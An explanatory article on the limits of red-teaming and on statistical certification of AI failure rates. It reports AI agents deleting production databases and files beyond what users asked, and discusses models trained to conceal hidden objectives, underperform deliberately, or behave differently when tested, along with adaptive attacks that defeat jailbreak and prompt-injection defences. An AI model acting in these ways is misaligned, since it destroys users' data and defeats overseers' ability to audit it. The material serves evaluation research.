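# Discovering versus certifying AI failure modes before deployment

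## What is the difference between finding failures and certifying that none remain?

AI developers test their systems before release to learn how those systems can go wrong. Regulations and company commitments require developers to identify and assess risks. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda by AI scientists from several countries, these assessments determine whether companies can deploy systems that cost billions of dollars.

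Testers often conclude that a system fails in a particular way. Concluding that it does not fail in that way, or does so too rarely to matter, takes different and usually much more evidence. People nevertheless tend to treat a long, fruitless search for failures as that evidence.

A *failure mode* is a repeatable way in which an AI system does something harmful or unintended, such as a coding assistant wiping a folder whenever a user asks it to tidy up. A single odd answer that nobody can reproduce may or may not point to a failure mode. *Red-teaming* is a deliberate search, by people or software, for inputs and situations that make a system fail. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms*, by Friedler, Singh and colleagues, traces the practice to military training and then to computer security. Its purpose is to make an organisation aware of risks. According to *Red Teaming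 AI Red Teaming* (2025), the organisation need not address every risk that a red team finds, but it gains a great deal from a broad view of potential failure modes before deployment. *Deployment* means putting a system into operational use, where people and businesses rely on what it does.

*Certification* here means a justified claim that a stated failure is absent, or rarer than a stated rate, under stated conditions. A developer's own engineers can certify a system in this sense if their evidence is good enough. Official approval is not required, and it is not sufficient without such evidence.

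### One example against every possible input

At the security conference DEFCON in August 2023, more than 2,200 people took turns attacking eight language models. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number. Friedler and colleagues report more than 2,000 submissions for it, of which more than a thousand worked. One success would have been enough to prove that the failure existed. Even if every submission had failed, the next person might still have found wording that worked, so the failure could not have been ruled out.

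A single example is enough to show that some input causes a failure. Certifying that none does is a claim about every possible input, and no number of unsuccessful attempts can cover them all. When a test doesn't produce the failure, either the system lacks it or the testers did not manage to bring it out. CeSIA's *Limitations*, part of an AI safety textbook, illustrates this with a capability. GPT-4 at first looked unable to play Minecraft, but it played well once researchers built the right supporting software around it.

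A single example can prove that a failure mode exists, but only if everyone agrees that the result is a failure, which is easy for a leaked card number and hard for "unfairness". It also gives almost no idea of how often the failure happens.

The difference between finding failures and certifying that none remain predates modern AI. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra (1970) considered a computer at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit accepted 2^54 different pairs of numbers, about 18 quadrillion. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, yet trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform a negligible fraction of those multiplications in its working life, but nobody knew in advance which ones, so every one had to be right. He concluded that program testing can be used "to show the presence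 of bugs, but never to ...".

Language models have far more possible inputs to test. A vocabulary of only a thousand words allows 10^30 ten-word instructions, more than fifty trillion times the number of inputs Dijkstra's multiplier accepts. Most of them are nonsense, but real instructions are also longer, draw on more words and arrive with files and earlier conversation attached.

Dijkstra's solution was to reason from the mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. That approach is mostly unavailable for current AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

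His remark slightly overstates the problem. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* lists exceptions. When the possible inputs are few, a tester can try them all. When someone has proved that inputs fall into classes that behave alike, one test from each class is enough. Neither method is realistic for a general-purpose model that accepts free text, but both can work for narrow software around the model, such as the code that decides whether a delete command goes through.

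Bengio and colleagues state that when a red team identifies no risks, this does not imply that the risks are low. Earlier work shows that bugs often evade detection, particularly when the red team has limited access or resources. The results also depend on the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the tools that the model can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the worst behaviour a red team finds is typically only a lower bound on the worst that the model could do.

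Some developers already act on this. In 2025, several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, even though the companies had not shown that they would. Treating that uncertainty as a reason for caution seems right.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a clean result is still useful because it can be strong evidence against a common failure, even though it is very weak evidence against a rare one.

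### Three claims that release documents run together

When developers release a new model, they often publish a description of the tests they ran, usually called a "system card". Suppose one includes the sentence "We red-teamed the model extensively and resolved the issues we found." This supports the claim that the developers fixed the failures they found. It doesn't show that no others remain, so a hurried reader who concludes that the model is safe is inferring too much.

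Finding failures supports a "found and fixed" claim, meaning that the developer looked for failures, found some and fixed them. OpenAI made such a claim about its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Its staff had noticed that Codex models were more likely to attempt data-destroying actions when they ran into edits a user had made mid-task. So they trained the new model alongside a simulated user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded it for leaving those edits alone. They also added prompting to make the model clarify such conflicts before proceeding, and built a new evaluation of destructive actions to check whether the change had worked. This is sensible engineering and better documented than most, but the training targeted one trigger, and users can lose data in many other ways.

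By July 2026, users of a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, were reporting lost data. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) collects their accounts. One user lost nearly every file on his Mac during a cleanup task. Another lost a production database (the live one a business runs on) after the model ran destructive tests unprompted. In every reported case, the user had given the model full access to the machine, with no sandbox (a restricted environment that limits what a program can touch). Because this was a different model, the reports do not refute the earlier fix, but they show how little a fix in one model guarantees about the next. Here too, OpenAI already knew about this kind of failure, having classed unauthorised destructive actions as a serious form of misbehaviour in the model's June system card.

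A rate claim goes further by putting a numerical upper limit on how often the failure occurs in a stated kind of use. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026), a paper on groups of AI agents that interact under shared rules, bases its certification procedure on such claims. The evaluator certifies a rule only if the measured rates of collapse and exploitation under it fall below stated limits. Evaluators can use the same procedure for other deployments, but each certificate covers only one, and they have to repeat the measurements after any change to the resources, model, prompt or rule.

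Published documents rarely contain enough information to support a claim about a failure rate. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models and found only one measurement reported with exact counts of both failures and trials.

A developer might also claim that no input can cause the failure. For a system that takes free text, no feasible amount of testing from the outside can establish this. It takes a proof or a hard limit in the software around the model, and even a proof shows only that software conforms to its written specification. For the models themselves, Bengio and colleagues write that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A developer can still sometimes make the claim about a whole product. For example, if the model has no path of any kind to a delete command, no prompt will make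 it delete anything.

### What a certificate has to name

A rate claim means very little until its author has named the failure, the population of uses, the bound, the confidence and the assumptions.

The failure needs a definition precise enough that two people reading the same log would agree on whether it happened. This matters because a failure rate depends on the testing as well as the model. Kaur points out that it varies with how the testers tried to provoke the failure, how they scored the outputs, what kind of attacker they had in mind and how they drew their sample. For example, a stricter judge will count more failures in the same outputs.

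The population is the set of uses that the number describes, and somebody has to decide what counts as one use. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an earlier chatbot model. The card reports that four of 328 test prompts produced a response that the evaluation judged more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of about 1.2% per prompt. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and for one of the four prompts the model went wrong in only about half of its responses. Users would care about the rate per response, because responses are what they receive, but the published figures aren't enough to calculate it. The example also shows that one acceptable response to a prompt doesn't rule out failures on that same prompt.

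The bound is the number itself, such as "fewer than one use in 10,000". A 95% confidence level means that the method used to calculate the bound sets it too low at most one time in twenty, provided its assumptions hold.

A certificate is most likely to be wrong because one of those assumptions is false. The developer may have changed the model or given it new tools since the test, or the model may behave differently when it detects a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that evaluation reports document the system version, the environment, the task, the method used to draw out the behaviour, the criteria for success and the assumptions that connect these to real risk. Readers of such a report can at least check whether the system on sale is the one the developer tested.

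### An agent that can delete records

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, performs one million tasks a day for business customers. It updates accounts, merges duplicates and closes old files, so it has permission to delete customer records permanently. The failure mode of interest is that it deletes a record the customer did not ask it to delete.

Real agents have failed in the same way as this hypothetical one. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes another agent that created duplicates by mistake and, while trying to delete them, also deleted the whole production database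 of DataTalks.Club. According to the AI Incident Database, in April 2026 an agent working on a task in a test environment deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, whose software serves car-rental businesses.

Suppose a red-teamer tests the million-task agent on a copy of the system and asks it to "clean up the duplicate accounts for Smith". Two customers have that name, and the agent deletes one customer's account. The tester runs the task ten more times and sees the same deletion in six. The bug report contains the instruction, the state of the database, the agent's log and that count. This is enough to show that the failure mode exists and to give the engineers something to fix, but they still don't know how many other instructions lead to the same loss.

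A certificate would read quite differently:

> In fewer than one in ten million tasks like those customers submitted in March, version 3.1 of the agent permanently deletes a record the customer did not ask it to delete (95% confidence). This claim assumes that the agent behaves in testing as it does in use, that its permissions stay the same, and that nobody deliberately tries to trick it.

Every part of that claim can turn out to be false, which makes it worth having. The bound has to be a number because "we tested thoroughly and saw no deletions" is compatible with very different failure rates. At one million tasks a day, a failure in one task out of 10,000 means about a hundred wrongful deletions daily, while one in ten million means about 36 a year. Whether even the lower rate is acceptable is for the people accountable for the losses to decide.

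PocketOS got its data back, apparently in full (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Its cloud provider, Railway, happened to keep separate disaster backups for events such as hardware failure, and has since changed its system to delay deletions.

A company that can restore deleted records can tolerate learning about a rare deletion failure from the first customer affected. When deletion is permanent, fixing the system after that customer loses a record helps only later customers. The first customer has to be protected before release, and a list of the failures testers happened to find doesn't protect against one they missed.

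## How does red-teaming find failures, and when does it stop finding them?

Before anyone has found a failure, the organisers of a red-teaming exercise decide what would count as harm, where to look for it and how long to look. These decisions strongly affect which failures turn up.

### The steps of an exercise

A red-teaming exercise starts with a *threat model*, which describes what the testers are trying to make happen and under what conditions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, divide it into the criteria for success, the range of goals an attacker might have, and the attacker's resources, information and constraints. For the record-deleting agent described earlier, success would mean a wrongful deletion. A customer might cause one by wording requests carelessly, or an outsider might cause one by planting instructions in a file that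 the agent will read. A team that considers only careless customers won't learn what the outsider could do.

The organisers then write instructions for the testers. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from "make the AI behave badly" to a single named risk with its own list of subcategories. To test the effect of wording, they gave one attacking model 45 versions of the instructions, adapted from five real templates, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. Instructions that named either a broad area of harm or one very specific harm led to more successful attacks than instructions of intermediate specificity. Attacks also succeeded more often when the instructions gave examples of harm, and less often when they defined harm explicitly. The result on definitions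 is awkward for certification, which needs a precise definition, but it rests on differences among only five templates and so is weaker evidence than the result on specificity.

The organisers also choose how much the testers can see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. With the least access, testers send inputs and read the final output, as a customer would. With more access, they also see the scores the model gives to possible outputs, which can show that a failed attempt came close. With full access, they can inspect the model's parameters and internal states. Testers of the agent would also need its logs and a copy of the database, or they might cause a deletion without noticing.

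A tester tries something, looks at the model's response and uses it to decide what to try next. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, testers had between thirty minutes and two weeks to do this.

Testers then have to decide which attempts succeeded. When there are thousands, they usually use software, and the measured success rate depends on which software they choose. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight automatic scorers on the same 1,040 responses from two models and got success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator saw little difference between the models (4.2% and 5.0%), but one scorer made the first model look weaker and another made the second look weaker. The scorers all agreed on 928 responses, but the 112 on which they disagreed included 39 of the 48 that the annotator had marked as successes.

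Some attack attempts never get a proper score, for example because the call crashed or the provider blocked the response. According to *Agentic Security* (2026), most testing tools silently record these as failed attacks. If successful attacks are more likely than failed ones to go unscored, the system looks safer than it is.

Repair and retesting come last. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends that organisations track the issues found, rank them by risk, fix them and check that the fixes have not caused new problems. Without this, it argues, the exercise is only a performance. In the example of the two Smiths, the developers might make the agent ask for confirmation whenever two accounts share a name. They would then rerun the instruction that caused the deletion, and variations on it. They would also run ordinary tasks to check that the agent does not ask for confirmation so often that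 it stops being useful.

### Why repairs say little about the remaining failures

The retest can show that the agent now handles the two Smiths properly. It provides almost no evidence about a deletion triggered by a misread date or a half-finished merge, because the repair didn't address those. The failures on the list are also the ones this search was good at finding. Once the developers have fixed them, most of the remaining failures are ones the search tends to miss, so running it again is a poor way to look for them.

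Developers can attempt a more general repair by training a model on many known attacks, hoping it learns to resist unfamiliar ones too. Nasr and colleagues tested this approach and several others by attacking 12 published defences against *jailbreaks*, in which users get a model to do what its developer has forbidden, and *prompt injections*, in which someone else's text redirects a model away from the user's task. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers used *adaptive attacks*, which an attacker adjusts to the specific defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

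A fixed collection of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against one of the training-based defences. An adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time in the same test environment. A detector that screens inputs did somewhat better than most defences, but the attack still succeeded 71% of the time.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so scoring errors are an unlikely explanation. However, they picked whichever attack seemed most promising for each defence and assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the 90% figure isn't a forecast of what an ordinary attacker would achieve. It does show that the original figures were near zero mainly because the old attacks were weak.

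Training can sometimes do better than this. Nasr and colleagues point to earlier work on image-recognition models, where developers gained real robustness by generating fresh attacks throughout training. Even then, the models became more robust only to the kinds of attack used in training.

### People, programs and auditing agents

Nasr and colleagues also compared people with automated search. More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. On a selected subset of scenarios, the participants together succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. This is good evidence for inviting a crowd, but weaker evidence that a typical person beats a program, since hundreds of people were competing with one automated method.

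Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) seem at first to have found the reverse in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 hacking challenges involving language models. Users who used automation solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

These figures come from activity logs, not from an experiment, and people who can automate an attack probably know more about attacks. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work. The labelling rules favoured automation too. They initially counted any session with more than 1,000 requests as automated and any with ten or fewer as manual, so someone who gave up after five messages counted as a manual failure. Persistence may therefore explain a good part of the gap. On some challenges that needed creative reasoning, people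 who succeeded by hand did so about five times faster than those who used automation.

Automation has since become much easier to use. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes an AI agent that plans and runs attacks from goals written in ordinary language. In a case study by its builders, the agent ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, and about 85% succeeded. This shows that failures in that model had become easy to find, but not how many the agent missed.

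To measure what a search overlooks, researchers need a system whose failures they already know. They can make one by planting a failure in a model. This model serves as a *positive control*, which they use to measure how often a test procedure detects the failure. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the way its answers earned rewards, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams who did not know the objective used auditing tools to look for it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it and one did not.

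The auditors' access to a model can decide the outcome of such a game. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another 2025 experiment, by Taylor and colleagues, in which querying models from outside was not enough for auditors to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming on tests.

Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because players who have learned the answer can't play again. *AuditBench* therefore replaces the people with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers from one company. They trained the models not to disclose these behaviours. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The researchers counted the attempt as a success if any guess was right.

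Using chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which had another model write a wide variety of prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Results depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools, and no tool beat chat alone by more than about two percentage points.

A stronger investigator would probably find more. But behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, so real audits could also go worse.

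Extra information sometimes made the agent less successful. In one set-up, the agent could read transcripts from a separate automated audit. The number of runs in which it recognised models that defer to mistaken users rose from 17 to 41 out of 64, but for models with a hidden concern for animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and many pursued ideas from the transcripts instead. Their overall success rate fell to 30.9%. A developer who had used only one of these set-ups could not have told which behaviours the other was better at finding.

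### Why attack success rates are often not comparable

An *attack success rate* is often the share of goals that an attacker eventually reaches, rather than the share of individual attempts that succeed. The two can be very different, even for the same people attacking the same systems. In the logs that Mulla and colleagues studied, 1.97% of individual attempts succeeded, yet users eventually solved 48.79% of the challenges they tried.

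Chouldechova and colleagues found this mismatch in a published study that reported an 89% success rate for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for an established one. The study's researchers scored one response to each harmful request when testing the established method. When testing their own, they generated 392 responses to each request, had a scoring model pick the most promising, and counted a success if that one worked.

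The number of tries makes an enormous difference. If each try has an independent probability *p* of success, the probability of at least one success in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A method with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392), so a method that rarely works can appear highly effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also made plain requests 50 times each, with no jailbreak, and got at least one success on 83% of them. Another study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaking methods on the same model. The two teams used different scorers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the jailbreaking method added little.

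Equal numbers of tries would not be enough to make a comparison fair, because a scorer can make different mistakes on different systems. The rate it reports on average is:

measured rate = (share of real failures it catches × true rate) + (share of acceptable responses it wrongly flags × (1 − true rate))

Suppose two systems both fail on half of all requests. On system A, the scorer catches 76% of the failures and wrongly flags 16% of the acceptable responses, so it reports a failure rate of 38% + 8% = 46%. On system B, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so it reports 45% + 15% = 60%. The systems are equally unsafe and the scorer is right 80% of the time on both, but B looks considerably worse.

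The prompts may also be a poor match for the harm being tested. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that a study had used to test whether models would break OpenAI's rules on political activity. Answering would clearly have broken the rules for only one prompt, while seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A high success rate on such prompts is weak evidence about a model's safety.

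Comparisons between systems can still be valid when testers use the same goals, number of tries and conditions, and check the scorer's errors separately on each system. Published reports often don't give enough detail to tell whether testers did this.

### Estimating the chance of finding something new

A red team has to decide when to stop testing. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) describes a meeting with a company whose automated testing tool helped to certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much testing was enough, and individual security researchers decided when to stop, mostly from experience.

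Böhme wanted to give them something better, and found it in ecology. Biologists who collect insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how likely the next insect is to belong to a new one. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied the same method to *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs to see which ones make software misbehave. The method uses the Good–Turing estimate:

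chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once ÷ number of attempts

Suppose a red team makes 2,000 attempts on the record-deleting agent. It sees some kinds of failure dozens of times and 12 kinds exactly once. The estimate is 12 ÷ 2,000, or 0.6%. At that rate, the team can expect about one new kind of failure in its next 170 attempts.

If the 2,000 attempts were shuffled, the last one would reveal a new kind of failure only if none of the other 1,999 had shown that kind. Assuming that each attempt reveals at most one kind, this is true of exactly 12 attempts, the ones whose kind was seen once, which is why the formula counts those kinds. If the next attempt resembles the earlier ones, its chance of revealing a new kind should be about 12 in 2,000.

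If the team had seen every kind at least twice, the estimate would be zero. That would be a good reason to stop this search and try a different one, but it wouldn't show that the agent had no other failures.

The estimate varies a lot when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example with 15 answers from a language model, in which three meanings appear exactly once. The estimate is 3 ÷ 15 = 20%, close to the 21% built into the example. One more or one fewer such meaning would have moved it to about 27% or 13%. With 12 kinds seen once in 2,000 attempts, the estimate is steadier, though repeating the exercise could easily produce 8 or 16.

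A bigger difficulty is that red-teamers learn as they go, but the formula treats early, clumsy attempts and later, well-aimed ones as interchangeable. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, studied testing tools that adapt in a similar way and found that standard estimates fell well below the true risk. An engineer who relied on those estimates might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk.

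The estimate can also be too high when one input reveals many linked items at once. In an example from Lee and Böhme's *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2025), the hundredth run of a program enters a new region and raises the number of items seen once from 4 to 1,021. The formula then gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They avoid this by counting the runs that revealed an item seen only once, instead of the items themselves. For a red team that adapts, an estimate that is too low seems more serious, because it could lead the team to stop early.

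The estimate also depends on how the team sorts its findings. Treating a deletion caused by matching names and one caused by matching email addresses as the same kind may leave fewer kinds seen only once, which would lower the estimate without making the agent any safer. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which proposes using Good–Turing estimates for deployed machine-learning systems, treats the choice of categories as a key step. The count also omits failures that the scorer can't recognise, such as leaked records when it checks only for deleted ones.

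Even with good data, the 0.6% is not the chance that a customer will meet a new failure, because the red team chose its 2,000 attempts to cause trouble and customers choose their tasks for other reasons. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) makes the same point about fuzzing, where a defect that is common in machine-generated inputs may be rare among users, or the reverse. The paper applies the same formula to defects that real users encounter during a trial release, which gives an estimate for users. This requires a record of every encounter, since a bug list with one entry per defect would make every defect look as if it had occurred once. The estimate is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation with samples of 25 encounters, it was at least as high as the true value only 53% of the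 time.

The estimate also doesn't cover what a different search would find. A team that knew only the fixed set of attacks in the tests by Nasr and colleagues could have run them until nothing new appeared and arrived at an estimate close to zero, even though the adaptive attack would still have succeeded 96% of the time.

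## How much does a clean test result prove?

Suppose the record-deleting agent completes 10,000 test tasks without a wrongful deletion. Suppose also that the testers drew those tasks at random from the kind customers submit, that the tasks succeed or fail independently of one another, and that the testers would notice any wrongful deletion. These generous assumptions let us calculate what the clean result proves, which is less than most people would guess.

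### The rule of three

If the agent fails each task independently with probability *p*, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of one in 1,000, only about one in 22,000 tests of 10,000 tasks would be clean, so a clean result practically rules that rate out. At a failure rate of one in 100,000, about 90% of such tests would be clean, so a clean result is almost no evidence against that rate.

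The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described for doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, and stated it for samples larger than 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can't rule out a complication rate of 3%.

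For the agent, 10,000 clean tests give an upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 tasks. At one million tasks a day, that would allow up to 300 wrongful deletions daily. Lowering the bound to one deletion a day takes about three million clean tests. The certificate imagined earlier, with its limit of one in ten million, takes about 30 million.

A clean result from a small test proves very little. In an example from *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) involving an invented customer-refund agent, no failures in 25 attempts is consistent with a failure rate as high as 13.7%, and none in 60 with a rate as high as 6.0%. These limits are slightly higher than the rule of three would give because they come from a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error on the upper side.

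A tester who sees one failure in *n* tasks can still bound the failure rate, but the limit rises from about 3 ÷ *n* to about 4.7 ÷ *n*. With one deletion in 4.7 million tasks, for example, the tester can claim a rate of at most one in a million.

### Why the bound is a poor forecast

The 300 deletions a day is an upper bound, not a prediction. Above that rate, a clean result would start to be surprising. But the agent may never delete a record wrongly, which would also produce a clean result.

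The distinction matters when people use bounds to make later decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a paper on estimating the risk of events that have not yet happened, warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire in such decisions and recommends openly using all the available information instead. Suppose version A of the agent has passed 1,000 tests without a wrongful deletion, while version B has made two in 10,000. The 95% upper bounds are 0.3% for A and about 0.06% for B. Anyone choosing by the bound would pick B, the only version with a known failure. That may well be the right choice, but a high bound alone doesn't show whether a system is bad or just hasn't been tested much.

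*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together compounds their pessimism. Suppose the agent can delete a record by mistake in ten different ways, and testers run 10,000 separate clean tests for each. Each set of tests gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, and the ten bounds add up to 0.3%. But if the ten rates totaled 0.3%, the chance of getting 100,000 clean tests would be about one in ten trillion. The correct 95% bound on the total is still 0.03%.

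### How far a clean result should change a belief

The rule of three doesn't account for how likely the failure seemed before the test. Kaur includes this by comparing two possibilities, that the system is bad and fails at rate *p*, or that it is acceptable and fails at some fraction *r* of that rate. Her paper is a preprint by a single researcher at a security company's laboratory, but the main results take a few lines to rederive.

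The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the bad system divided by the chance of getting it from the acceptable one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

The new odds that the system is bad are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 means the test was uninformative, and a ratio near zero means it was strong evidence that the system is acceptable.

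Kaur sets *r* at one half, because safety reports most often claim a 50% improvement, and applies the formula to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. If the bad system fails once in a thousand prompts, it has a 59.4% chance of a clean result, compared with 77.1% for the acceptable system. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, so someone who first thought the two equally likely should still see a 44% chance that the system is bad. If the bad system fails once in a hundred prompts, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance that the system is bad drops to about 7%.

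Kaur calls the 59.4% a *false-certification* probability, meaning the chance that a system with this failure passes the test. The name is easy to misread as the chance that a system that passes has the failure, which also depends on how common the failure is among the systems tested. If 10% of systems have the one-in-a-thousand failure and the rest never fail, about 6% of those that pass will have it. If half of the systems have it, about 37% of those that pass will.

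She also finds that at a 1% failure rate, a clean result on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. This is correct but less surprising than it sounds, because at that rate a single failure also favours the acceptable system. A bad system would produce about five failures and an acceptable one between two and three. Below a rate of about 0.13%, a single failure is the stronger evidence. If the bad system fails once in 10,000 prompts, for example, one failure nearly doubles the odds that the system is bad, while a clean result lowers them by less than 3%.

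### How much evidence a release needs

The amount of evidence needed depends on what a mistake would cost. Releasing is the better choice when the chance that the system is bad, times the cost of a wrong release, is less than the chance that it is acceptable, times the cost of an unnecessary delay. If a wrong release costs 100 times as much as a delay, the odds that the system is bad have to fall to 1 in 100 before release makes sense. Starting from even odds, the clean result needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or lower. In general:

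required ratio = 1 ÷ (cost of a wrong release relative to a delay × starting odds that the system is bad)

Setting the likelihood ratio equal to this and solving for *n* gives the number of clean tests:

*n* ≈ −ln(required ratio) ÷ [*p* × (1 − *r*)]

Kaur's exact figures are below, next to the number of tests needed to keep the probability of false certification under 5%. By the rule of three, that number is about 3 divided by the failure rate to be ruled out.

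| Failure rate of the bad system | Clean tests to keep false certification under 5% | Clean tests if a wrong release costs 100 times a delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

The number of tests needed depends much less on how bad a mistake would be than on how rare the failure is. If a wrong release is 10,000 times as bad as a delay instead of 100 times, the number of tests only doubles, because it grows with the logarithm of that ratio. A failure that is a hundred times rarer takes a hundred times as many tests. Starting with more trust in the system doesn't reduce the number much either. Someone who initially sees only a 10% chance that the system is bad still needs about 48,000 clean tests at the 0.01% failure rate.

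The assumption about the acceptable system matters more. If it never fails at all, the 92,097 tests drop to about 46,000. If it fails 90% as often as the bad one, they rise to about 460,000, because the two systems are then very hard to tell apart. A developer could pick the value of *r* that makes the test look sufficient, so the choice belongs in the report along with the result. (Putting one price on a wrong release is also much harder when the harm is permanent.)

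### Why a good search beats a long one

The likelihood ratio also applies when the test is a whole red-teaming campaign. It then depends on how often such a campaign finds the failure in a bad system and how often it reports one in an acceptable system. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that catches 90% of bad systems and flags 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result from that campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. Reaching the same ratio with fixed prompts, with a failure rate of one in a thousand, takes about 4,400 prompts. Three independent clean campaigns would meet the standard for a release whose failure would be 100 times as harmful as a delay.

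A high rate of successful attacks does not by itself make a clean result strong evidence. A campaign that reports a failure in 90% of bad systems and 85% of acceptable ones finds nothing in 10% and 15% of them, respectively, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of two thirds. Five such results together are weaker evidence than a single clean result from one of the more discriminating campaigns.

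The calculation depends on counting the tests correctly. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last response, has run one campaign, which counts as one trial. A second trial means starting again with a different tester or a fresh random seed, and no shared notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial. This is easy to do because the logs already show the number of prompts.

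Kaur's 90% and 10% are made up for illustration. To replace the 90% with a real figure, testers have to run their search on positive controls. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but that almost none report how often their procedures succeed on them. *AuditBench* did report this. With its best tool, the auditing agent found the planted behaviour in 58.0% of runs. If that rate held for the failure being tested, and the agent never raised a false alarm, one clean audit would lower the chance that a system is bad from 50% to about 30%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest group of models, the chance would fall only to about 44%. Real searches may do much better or worse, but a developer who hasn't measured its own search's success rate has no grounds for assuming 90%.

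Measuring a red team's error rates takes a fair number of controls. If the team finds the planted failure in ten models out of ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three. The false-alarm rate is harder to measure, because it requires models that everyone agrees are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit on it when no estimate is available, which is the cautious choice. The controls also have to be realistic, since a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test may get past a search that catches every planted failure.

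### Why similar prompts count for less

Testers usually produce 10,000 tasks by writing a few hundred templates and varying the names, dates and wording. If the agent handles one version of "merge these two accounts" properly, it will probably handle the next one too, so the second version adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

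Here *m* is the number of tests in each cluster, and ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a cluster agree, from 0 for no more than chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the *effective sample size*. With 25 versions of each template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 10,000 tests give about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. This raises the bound for the agent from 300 wrongful deletions a day to roughly 1,000.

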